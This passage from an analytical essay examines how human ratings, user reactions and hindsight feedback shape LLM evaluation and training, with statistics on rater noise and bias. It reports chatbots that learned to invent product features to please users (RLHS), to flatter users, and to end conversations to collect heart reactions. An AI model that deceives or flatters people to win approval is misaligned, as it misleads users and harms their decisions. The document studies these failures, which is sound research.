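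Guerdan and colleagues simulated how much the rating form matters when a developer uses human ratings to choose an LLM judge. One rating per item on a form that covered every case led to choices as good as three ratings per item on a form that didn't. In a related simulation of decisions about whether to allow a reply, the decision based on a single rating differed from the one based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items. The researchers set how much the simulated raters disagreed, so the 30% isn't an estimate for any real product.

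### How much of the disagreement is taste

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the split pairs and noted possible reasons for each split. A pair could have several.

| Possible reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

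Raters in MultiPref also often disagreed about refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements. They concluded that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not rater error.

That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. Two replies usually differ in length or format, so a careless vote can look like a preference for short replies. Evidence that the same people keep choosing short replies would be more convincing.

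*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides a little evidence of disagreement among raters. Its raters compared stories by models that reason before writing with stories by similar models that don't. One rater favored the reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most questions, while another preferred their stories overall only 37% of the time. The percentages suggest that each person made about 30 comparisons, so the 37% could be due to chance. The paper also singles out these two raters because they differ so much.

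### What random errors do to a win rate

Suppose one model's reply is better in a share p of pairs, and raters pick the wrong reply in a share q of pairs, regardless of which model wrote it. Then

measured win rate = p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q = 0.5 + (1 − 2q) × (p − 0.5)

If raters get a fifth of their votes wrong, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%, and 52% appears as 51.2%. The better model still leads on average as long as fewer than half of the votes are wrong. A rater who votes at random is wrong half the time, so a fifth of votes would be wrong if 40% of raters voted at random and the rest made no mistakes.

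Random errors mainly make a study more expensive. If m is the measured win rate, then the number of comparisons that gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is

comparisons = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(m × (1 − m)))² ÷ (m − 0.5)²

To have an 80% chance of telling a 52% win rate from 50%, a test needs about 4,900 comparisons if raters make no errors, and about 13,600 if they get a fifth of votes wrong. The earlier figure of 1,500 comparisons for Meta's 52.5% win rate gives only about an even chance of detecting a true rate of that size, and an 80% chance would take about 3,100. Noise also weakens the correlation between rater scores and live results across many experiments.

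A developer could spend the extra money on more pairs or on more raters for each pair. If three raters each err independently on a fifth of pairs, their majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. The study then needs about 7,800 pairs, but that takes 23,400 votes, compared with 13,600 when each pair has one rater. More pairs are therefore the better purchase for a developer who only wants to know which model is better overall. Several raters per pair are worth paying for when the label of each pair matters, for example in checking a reward model. The additional raters help less if everyone makes the same mistake on a pair.

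### Meta's three-rater experiment

The experiment in which three of Meta's raters judged each pair of replies also shows how noisy labels can hide an improvement. Nie and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the votes, a pointwise model that scores each reply separately and a pairwise model that processes both together. They tested each kind before and after training, on single votes and on unanimous ones.

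| Reward model | Training labels | Accuracy on single votes | Accuracy on unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | None (before training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Pointwise | Unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| Pointwise | One random vote per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| Pairwise | None (before training) | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Pairwise | Unanimous pairs | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| Pairwise | One random vote per pair | 60.7% | 72.5% |

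Training on the unanimous pairs improved the pointwise model by four points when it was scored against unanimous votes, but showed no improvement when it was scored against single votes. Nie and colleagues conclude that a team needs several ratings per pair to measure whether a reward model has improved, although single ratings are good enough for training one. They caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement in training too.

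The formula for random errors suggests that such errors are only part of the explanation. If the unanimous votes were all correct and both sets of pairs were equally hard, the pointwise model's accuracy before training (66.8% on unanimous votes and 59.0% on single votes) would mean that 23% of single votes were wrong. That much error should shrink a four-point gain to about two points, so the trained model should have scored about 61% on single votes, but it scored 59%.

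Chance could explain the missing two points. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy figure would have a margin of error of three points, and the published results don't include confidence intervals. The two sets also probably weren't equally hard, and training may have helped the model mostly with the clearer pairs.

### When errors favor one model

Random errors affect both models equally, so on average they shrink the measured difference between the models without reversing it. Errors that affect one model more than the other can reverse it. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives this for LLM judges, and the same algebra applies to people who mark replies as good or bad.

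In an invented example, 60% of the old model's replies are good and 65% of the new model's are. Raters recognize 90% of the good replies and wrongly pass 20% of the bad ones. The measured scores are

old model = 0.9 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 62%

new model = 0.9 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 65.5%

The new model's lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, but it still leads. Now suppose raters recognize only 80% of the new model's good replies, perhaps because it explains things in an unfamiliar way. Its score becomes

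new model = 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59%

and the worse model appears to win by three points. Recognition of the new model's good replies only has to fall below about 85% for the order to reverse. In Schultzberg's own example, a judge that is three percentage points worse at recognizing one version's good replies turns a true gain of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25.

Side-by-side comparisons have the same weakness. If model A is better in 55% of pairs, and raters misjudge 15% of those pairs but judge all the others correctly, A wins only 47% of votes.

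Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this problem, but a developer can have careful reviewers check a sample of each model's replies and estimate the raters' error rate for each model. This works only when the reviewers can establish whether a reply is right, for example by running the code in it, so it can't be used for matters of taste, which have no correct answer.

### Different raters and different instructions

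Changing who rates can change many individual labels without changing how models rank. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two experts rated each pair of responses. To avoid breaking ties, Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs, but both produced the same ranking of six models.

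The models kept the same order partly by luck. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha put the chance of those two swapping places at 38%. For ten models evenly spaced over the same range, Jha estimated an 86% chance that the order would change somewhere, though this extrapolates from only six models.

Some of this difference may have little to do with expertise. The two experts who judged a pair disagreed about half the time, so two groups of experts might also have produced somewhat different win rates. Comparing such groups would show how much their win rates differ.

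Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, report a case in which the raters' preference between two systems reversed. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. In this one, AI systems researched a topic and wrote a report with citations. The team entered two systems for human comparison, one built on the open-weight model GLM-5 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Raters compared the reports in two batches, and the organizers calculated Bradley–Terry ratings for each batch.

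| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 17 | 25 |
| Raters' task | Compare the reports as a whole | List key facts from source documents, then compare the reports |
| Rating of the GLM-5 system | 1212.8 | 1049.0 |
| Rating of the GPT-5.6 Sol system | 1062.7 | 1124.7 |
| p-value | 0.006 | 0.110 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if raters had no overall preference. Chance is unlikely to explain the first result but could explain the second, so raters may have had no overall preference in Batch 2 rather than the opposite one.

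Raters who had just listed the key facts may have cared more about whether a report included them. An automatic check found that the Sol system covered more of the expected points in both batches. But the topics changed along with the instructions, so the instructions may not be the cause. A software fault in Batch 2 also made the GLM-5 system deliver a single 21-word sentence instead of its full report on one topic, and it lost all eight comparisons on that topic. To isolate the effect of the instructions, the organizers would need to randomly assign raters of the same reports to one set or the other.

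### Careless votes and how to find them

Visitors who vote on a public leaderboard have little reason to be careful. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and replaced some with random votes. Replacing 10% of the votes raised one of the three models they tracked from 39th place to 34th and lowered another from 36th to 41st, while the third stayed 21st.

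The random votes favored no model and would have changed win rates only slightly. Ignoring ties, if 10% of votes are random, 5% are wrong, and a true win rate of 52% becomes 51.8%. Models could still move five places because many were close together and each had only about 1,700 comparisons on average. The simulated shifts therefore reflect the uncertainty already present in the middle of the ranking as much as the harm done by careless voters.

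Deliberate votes are more harmful because they all push in one direction. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three models, and each rose by at least four places when 10% of votes were deliberately cast in its favor.

A website can't reliably find careless voters by looking for people who disagree with everyone else. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions. The students were motivated, had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement still ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the models and which quality they were judging. Removing votes that conflict with the majority would therefore remove careful votes too.

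In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) checked raters with a test that doesn't require them to agree. Each crowd worker chatted with five real chatbots and a deliberately bad one, which gave random replies with some words mixed in from other conversations. The researchers discarded the ratings of workers who didn't score the bad chatbot significantly lower than the real ones. Between 56% and 70% of workers passed in each of three runs. Those who failed spent slightly longer per conversation on average, so requiring a minimum time would not have caught them.

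Ji and colleagues also adjusted for harsh and lenient raters by measuring each score against that worker's own average and spread. When they repeated the study with the same ten chatbots, the average scores correlated at 0.97 with those from the first run. Individual ratings can be noisy and still produce stable averages, because random errors cancel out. But the test used to check workers only shows that a worker can tell a real chatbot from a broken one. A worker who passes may still be careless when judging between two good replies, which is the judgment a developer usually needs help with.

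### Users' ratings are noisy too

Live ratings from users aren't necessarily more consistent than ratings from paid raters. In the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition, Alexa users chatted with a randomly chosen chatbot from one of 15 university teams, then gave it one to five stars for whether they would like to talk to it again. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (Guo et al., 2018) found that ratings of the same chatbot had an average standard deviation of about 1.52 stars, compared with 1.41 if users had picked stars at random.

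Not all of this spread is error, since the same chatbot can have good and bad conversations. But the spread means that comparing chatbots with similar averages takes many ratings. The two highest averages among the six top-ranked chatbots were 3.51 and 3.38. The competition would need about 2,100 ratings of each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Two others averaged 3.21 and 3.19, and the same chance of detecting that difference would require about 90,000 ratings of each.

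The averages were informative despite the noise. Amazon also had people label replies that were wrong, irrelevant or inappropriate, and chatbots with more of these replies had lower average ratings (rank correlation −0.72). In another result from the competition, cited by Ji and colleagues, Amazon employees rated the chatbots 20% lower than ordinary users did, but the two groups' scores correlated at 0.93. Raters who are equally harsh to every chatbot don't change the ranking.

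A developer whose rater study conflicts with users' ratings therefore can't assume that the raters' scores are the less reliable ones. Live products usually have many more users than a study has raters, which reduces random error in users' average ratings but not errors that most users share. Guo and colleagues point out that a typical user rated only a few random chatbots, and so might not notice one that repeated itself across conversations.

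### Majority labels and split votes

Developers often reduce several votes on a pair to one majority label. This works well for careless mistakes, because the careful raters outvote the careless one. But it also exaggerates the lead of the more popular preference when raters differ in taste. Suppose 60% of people prefer model A's shorter replies, whatever the prompt. With one rater per pair, A wins 60% of pairs. With majority labels, it wins 65% with three raters and 73% with nine. The average of the individual votes stays at 60% regardless of the number of raters.

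Models trained on majority labels also get no information about where raters split. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted a similarly clear winner whether raters had split or agreed, even when the training data included every vote. They had more success with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply. LLM judges also tended to pick a clear winner where people had split, which can penalize an assistant for asking what an ambiguous prompt means.

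Some researchers weight raters by reliability instead of counting them equally. *STABLEVAL* (2026) compares its own approach with majority voting and with an older method called Dawid–Skene, which uses the pattern of everyone's answers to estimate how often each rater errs. Dawid–Skene assumes every item has one correct answer. This makes sense for factual questions, but on a question of taste the method can treat a minority preference as unreliability.

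The safest choice is to store every vote with an anonymous code for the rater, because a developer can calculate a majority label from the votes later but can't recover the votes from the label. HelpSteer2 originally included only combined scores, so Zhang and colleagues needed help from its creators to publish the individual ones.

Even a full count of votes doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one reply over another. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs, some raters found one reply significantly better while others found the other significantly better. Strong minority preferences like these could make a rater study and an A/B test disagree without any error in either. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer model A, and their breadth is 0.31 with A and 0.30 with model B. The other 40% strongly prefer B, and their breadth is 0.27 with A and 0.30 with B. If raters have the same tastes as users,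 A wins 60% of side-by-side comparisons. But average breadth is 0.294 with A and 0.300 with B, so a large enough A/B test would favor B.

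## Judgements made before the consequences are known

Even raters who make no mistakes and share the same tastes can choose the worse reply, because they judge it before its consequences are known. A rater usually reads the conversation so far and scores the next reply, while the user goes on to have the rest of the conversation and may act on the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on the long-term effects of personalised assistants, cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

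A judgement is myopic if it leaves out what happens after the reply. For any reply,

total value = immediate value + expected later value

where immediate value is what the user would have if the conversation ended there, and later value covers further replies and the results of the user's decisions. If reply A has the higher immediate value, it is also better overall unless B's later value exceeds A's by more than A's immediate lead. Myopia therefore changes the ranking only when the replies lead to sufficiently different futures.

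Raters may also try to predict how useful a reply will turn out to be and get it wrong. This can do more damage in training than ignoring later usefulness, because a reply can influence the prediction, for instance by promising that a product will do what the user needs.

### A clarifying question against a long guess

In an invented example, a user asks for a training plan for "my race in May" without giving the distance. The assistant can ask for the distance or write a full plan for a half marathon, which is the right guess 60% of the time. The user gains 10 points from a suitable plan, loses 2 for the effort of reading each plan, and loses 1 for answering a question. When the guess is wrong, half of users correct the assistant and get a suitable plan, and the other half give up.

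| | Immediate value | Later value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long guess | 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 | 0.4 × 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Clarifying question | −1 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 7 |

A myopic rater prefers the guess by 5 points, although the question is worth 1.4 points more in total. A rater who also assumes the race is a half marathon would value the plan at 8 points and prefer it by even more.

A guess that is correct with probability p has a total value of 2 + 6p, so guessing is better than asking the question, which is worth 7 points, when p is above 83%. If every misunderstood user corrected the assistant, the threshold would drop to 50%. The better reply therefore depends partly on what users do after a wrong guess, which a rater who sees only one reply can't observe.

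### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that assistants rarely ask questions because raters prefer complete answers, even ones that presume what the user meant. They propose that raters answer the assistant's question and read its next reply before choosing between asking and answering directly. If both work equally well, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

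They tested this with simulated raters, using search questions to which several people had given different answers. Models trained on the two-step choices scored 4–5% higher than models trained on single-reply choices on F1, a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong answers. This shows that the extra turn contains useful information, but because the raters were simulated, the test didn't measure how strongly human raters prefer guesses.

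Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. For each possible reply, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times, usually for a couple of turns. The reply's score is the average, over these continuations, of

task success − length penalty + an LLM judge's rating of engagement

and the researchers trained a small Llama model to produce replies that score well.

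One of the CollabLLM test cases closely resembles the training plan. A simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote a long answer that also removed punctuation and common words, which nobody had requested, while CollabLLM asked about the user's requirements. An LLM judge rated the long answer as more helpful. Both replies scored zero for task success, since the long answer was wrong and the question wasn't an answer yet. The question scored clearly higher on the measure that took later turns into account, and it led to working code.

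Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% across three simulated tasks over the best alternative, the original model instructed to ask questions. In mathematics, for example, correct answers rose from 25 to 33 out of 200 problems, or from 12.5% to 16.5%. Chance could easily produce that difference if the two sets of answers were independent samples.

The user study is more informative. Wu and colleagues had 201 paid crowd workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. People who used CollabLLM reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. They also finished 15.6% faster than people whose assistant had only been instructed to ask questions. One person in that last group complained of getting "the same questions over and over".

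The timing of the ratings also mattered. Participants rated the interaction every three turns, and between the sixth and ninth turns the original model's ratings fell while the other two assistants' ratings rose. But participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so an impatient user couldn't leave when the assistant asked a question. They also rated their own documents, and nobody tested whether readers liked them.

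CollabLLM also asked unnecessary questions when the request was already clear. On another test, it responded with a clarifying question to 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. If failing to clarify an ambiguous question is as bad as asking about a clear one, CollabLLM does better than the original model only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous.

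### Newer work on looking ahead

Two papers from late 2026 account for later consequences in training, in different ways. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) scores each question by how much it reveals immediately plus the average result of sampled continuations of the conversation. A question that reveals nothing loses points for wasting a turn. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) scores the finished conversation by task success minus the effort it required, measured in turns and length.

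The weight on effort largely determines how many questions are too many. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, task success and effort both run from 0 to 1, but effort has a weight of only 0.01. Even the longest possible conversation therefore loses no more than one percentage point of task success would add. Effort is almost a tie-breaker, which suits a patient simulated user. A developer could estimate a more realistic weight from how often real users leave after a question.

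In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), assistants helping simulated travellers make choices were wrong more often when they guessed early. They committed to a choice in 50 of their first replies, before the traveller had stated any preference, and 18 of those choices (36%) were wrong, compared with 2.0% of the 9,821 choices made later. Timing may not explain the whole gap, because the early choices came from only a few models and cases, but in later replies the assistants could at least use what the traveller had said.

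### Ratings before and after the outcome

In the work on clarifying questions, a question's later value comes mostly from the better answer that follows. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies advice that leads to a decision. It compares immediate ratings with hindsight ratings, which people or LLM judges give after learning the consequences.

Their chatbots advised simulated users on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the user needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see a table of each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The user can't see the features and has to ask.

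The researchers calculated the user's true utility from the table:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for a product without the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product ÷ the price paid

A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the user, made the decision and compared pairs of chatbot conversations. In one condition, it compared them straight after the conversations. In the other, called partial hindsight, it was first told whether the purchase met the requirement. Each kind of advice had 10,000 training comparisons.

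Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot with DPO, which adjusts it directly towards the preferred conversations in a fixed set, and with PPO, which is reinforcement learning with a reward model. These are the shopping results for a chatbot based on Llama 2, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
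| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction was almost perfect, but the average utility was −0.71, which is worse than buying nothing. At least 71% of the simulated users must have bought something unsuitable. The chatbots had learned to invent or exaggerate good features. One said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. PPO did significantly worse than DPO here, possibly because it lets the chatbot find new ways to score well on the reward model, as Meta's V12 may have done.

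### The test with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people through Prolific for ten of the shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained on partial hindsight. Both chatbots were based on Llama 3 and trained with DPO. Participants chose which questions to ask, read replies that the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

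| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by 0.05, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.33. A rater study that ended with the conversation would have found no clear difference, and thumbs-up clicks on the last reply might not have shown one either. After people learned the outcome, they rated the chatbot trained with hindsight more than a full point higher than the other. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for that chatbot but not for the other one.

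These intervals treat the participants as independent, but people in the same scenario read the same prepared replies. The study is therefore closer to ten test cases than to 200, although Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight chatbot consistently did better across the scenarios.

### What simulated consequences can prove

The simulation shows that a chatbot trained on immediate ratings can become both more pleasing and less useful. The researchers calculated utility from the product table, so the measured harm doesn't depend on an LLM judge's opinion. In the human study, real people were also pleased by the false claims until they learned the truth.

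Neither can show how often this happens with commercial assistants. The researchers designed a shop in which users had one strict requirement and no way to check a claim. Partial hindsight also reveals whether the product meets that requirement, which is most of what true utility measures, so a large improvement is unsurprising. Outside the shop, immediate feedback did much less damage. On a general test of false statements, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

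Even an inaccurate simulated future can remove the incentive to mislead. In this method, the simulator works out the outcome separately from what the chatbot said, so a false promise can't improve it. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, PPO still produced a positive utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator. But the simulator's mistakes can still distort the ratings. If it showed every borrower repaying on time, raters would never see the defaults, and their hindsight ratings would favor advice to borrow too much.

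The distance the simulation looks ahead matters too. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping after N steps when comparing two courses of action. If each step counts g times as much as the one before, and rewards can vary by at most R, the error is at most

g^(N+1) × R ÷ (1 − g)

With g = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 9 points for N = 0, 3.1 for N = 10 and 0.4 for N = 30. Looking further ahead helps, but capturing consequences that take years, such as those of a career change, may require a very long simulation. The proof covers only the error from cutting off the future, not mistakes in simulating it.

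### Flattering advice pleases raters and users

In the shop, people changed their minds when they learned that the product was unsuitable. People who receive bad personal advice may never find out so clearly that it was bad. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested sycophantic advice about conflicts between people in three experiments with 2,405 participants.

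In two of the experiments, participants read about a conflict and imagined being the person an online community had judged to be in the wrong. They then read one reply that sided with either that person or the community. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the chatbot had instructions to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

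The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version relative to the other one, for the first reading experiment and the live chat.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Among those who got the sycophantic version, 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

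People who read a reply to someone else's problem, much as raters do, and people who discussed their own conflict, much as users do, both preferred the sycophantic version. If a developer had compared the two versions with a rater study and then asked users whether they would return, both results would have favored the version that made people less willing to apologize. Agreement between raters and users is therefore weak evidence of quality when the same bias can affect both. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o also did well with users before its sycophancy became a scandal.

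This comparison has limits. The readers had to imagine being the person at fault, whereas an ordinary rater might side with the online community. Willingness to return was measured by stated intention rather than actual visits. In the live chat, nobody established who had been wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Because the alternative version condemned the user, the results reflect both the appeal of flattery and the unpleasantness of being blamed.

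### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot that presents several perspectives without taking sides. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations with it over three weeks, about situations in which the user's plan may have been unwise.

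People consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and understanding than the neutral one, and were more inclined to act on its advice. But at the end they were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). The difference was small and the measure exploratory, and the researchers found no significant effect on time spent with others or on intellectual humility.

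Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, so a longer test that measured only satisfaction would still have favored it. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who asked which assistant was most useful might therefore get a different answer from one who asked which assistant people wanted to keep.

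### When users don't want more flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a different pattern among 1,500 people making decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot or after talking to an ordinary or more sycophantic one.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. It still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer by 0.12. The more sycophantic chatbot did less to bring people with opposite leanings together. Participants also found it less useful and enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence (p < 0.10) that they were less willing to use it again.

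Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current assistants may already be about as agreeable as users want. That could explain why their result differs from the others, since Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with neutrality. The subject may also matter, because people may want reassurance about a quarrel with a friend but not about a stock forecast. In either case, raters and users don't always reward extra flattery, so a developer has to test for the bias instead of assuming it.

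### When a short judgement is enough

For many requests, a rater misses little by judging the answer before its consequences are known. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol needs one correct number. In the test set used by Zhang, Knox and Choi, 788 of 1,960 search questions had a single accepted answer, so a clarifying question could only add a turn. CollabLLM asked unnecessary questions, which shows that training for the longer conversation can make an assistant worse at such requests.

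People can misjudge an assistant's response even when a question has one right answer. The shoppers in *RLHS* were satisfied with false answers about whether a television had 8K resolution. Code either works or doesn't, but in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices fixing faulty machine-learning code did poorly with a highly sycophantic assistant, and most didn't notice the sycophancy. The crossword solvers also found a fluent but often wrong model helpful.

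The evidence best supports relying on short judgements when the request is clear, one reply can settle it, and the rater can check the answer before scoring it. Checking gives the rater some of the information that hindsight would provide. In the simulated shop, a rater with the product table could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution before anyone bought the television.

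## What reactions and return visits fail to measure

Users live with the consequences of an assistant's advice and most raters don't, so user behavior may seem the natural standard for checking raters. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta make this argument in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), noting that trained raters follow guidelines written by researchers, which may not match what the public wants. Irvine and colleagues made a similar case for Chai's chatbots in 2023. They considered ratings subjective, expensive and hard to scale, and assumed that people who enjoy a chatbot talk to it longer and come back more often.

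Someone has to interpret a click or a return visit, because the same visit can come from satisfaction, habit or a problem the assistant failed to solve. Han and colleagues call reactions a practical proxy and don't claim to measure true satisfaction. User behavior is still valuable evidence, since users bring their own tasks, notice delays and give up time they could spend elsewhere. A developer who overrules them because a panel preferred other replies may be wrong about what people want.

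### When people press thumbs-up

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict user signals from chats with Meta's characters and found four biases, one of which came from the timing of reactions. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and reacted only to the concrete answer that followed, so the models learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions.

In an invented example, two assistants satisfy their users equally well, and 2% of users press thumbs-up once they have their answer. One assistant answers immediately and gets a thumbs-up on 2% of its replies. The other asks a question first, so it sends two replies per conversation and gets a thumbs-up on 1% of them. Counting thumbs-ups per conversation would remove the difference, but a reward model that scores single replies would still learn that questions get no thumbs-up.

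People also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Training on these clicks rewards pleasantries, an effect that Nie and colleagues connect to the sycophancy in ChatGPT's April 2025 update.

The share of positive clicks also varied by use, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose the two uses get equally many clicks, and 90% of clicks on role-play and 40% of clicks on images are positive. A reward model could predict 75% of clicks correctly by guessing thumbs-up for all role-play and thumbs-down for all images. It would look accurate but give the same score to good and bad replies to the same prompt.

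Finally, the models paid too much attention to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the latest reply.

The last two biases matter less in an A/B test than in training. Random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of uses and moods, at least until the new version changes what people do with it. Timing and endings can still distort the test, because a version that asks more questions or says goodbye more often changes its thumbs-up rate.

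Predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation both trended upward from V7 to V12, much like the scores of Meta's main reward model. But the V12 launch reduced depth, which these predictions apparently did not signal either. Meta now uses them only to help select replies for the chat model to imitate.

### Meta's test of Love reactions

Han and colleagues worked on a different product, the Meta AI chatbot. Its users can press on a reply and choose a heart emoji, called the Love reaction, but only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had in training. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

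| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Lift in Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The published intervals correspond to lifts of 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. They are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one enthusiastic user can send many hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider.

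The aggressive version had learned to end conversations, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often send hearts as they leave. Both heart-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

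The goodbyes can't explain most of the gain, though. If messages with "bye" get twice the usual number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Han and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Many of the extra hearts may well have come, therefore, from people who liked a warmer chatbot.

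The reward model trained on raters' preferences scored the aggressive version's helpfulness 0.25 lower than the baseline's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that raters would prefer the baseline's replies about 56% of the time. Live reactions favored the aggressive version instead.

It is unclear whether the extra hearts led to extra visits. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a signal partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning, after adjusting for factors such as the number of first-day prompts. But the aggressive version raised the share by only 0.028 percentage points. If the study measured hearts per message, and if hearts themselves made people return, that increase would raise the odds by about 0.02%.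 It is more likely that satisfied people both send hearts and come back, in which case getting people to send more hearts would do little to bring them back.

Across ten earlier chatbot versions, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in A/B tests. An offline score can thus predict a live metric very well and still lead training to favor goodbyes, if the live metric is a poor guide to what users need.

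### Replies that keep people talking

Older research had already found that some user signals make better training targets than others. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would produce it. They generated 20 replies to each message and kept the one the classifier scored highest. Crowd workers compared these replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and an LLM judge labeled undesirable behavior.

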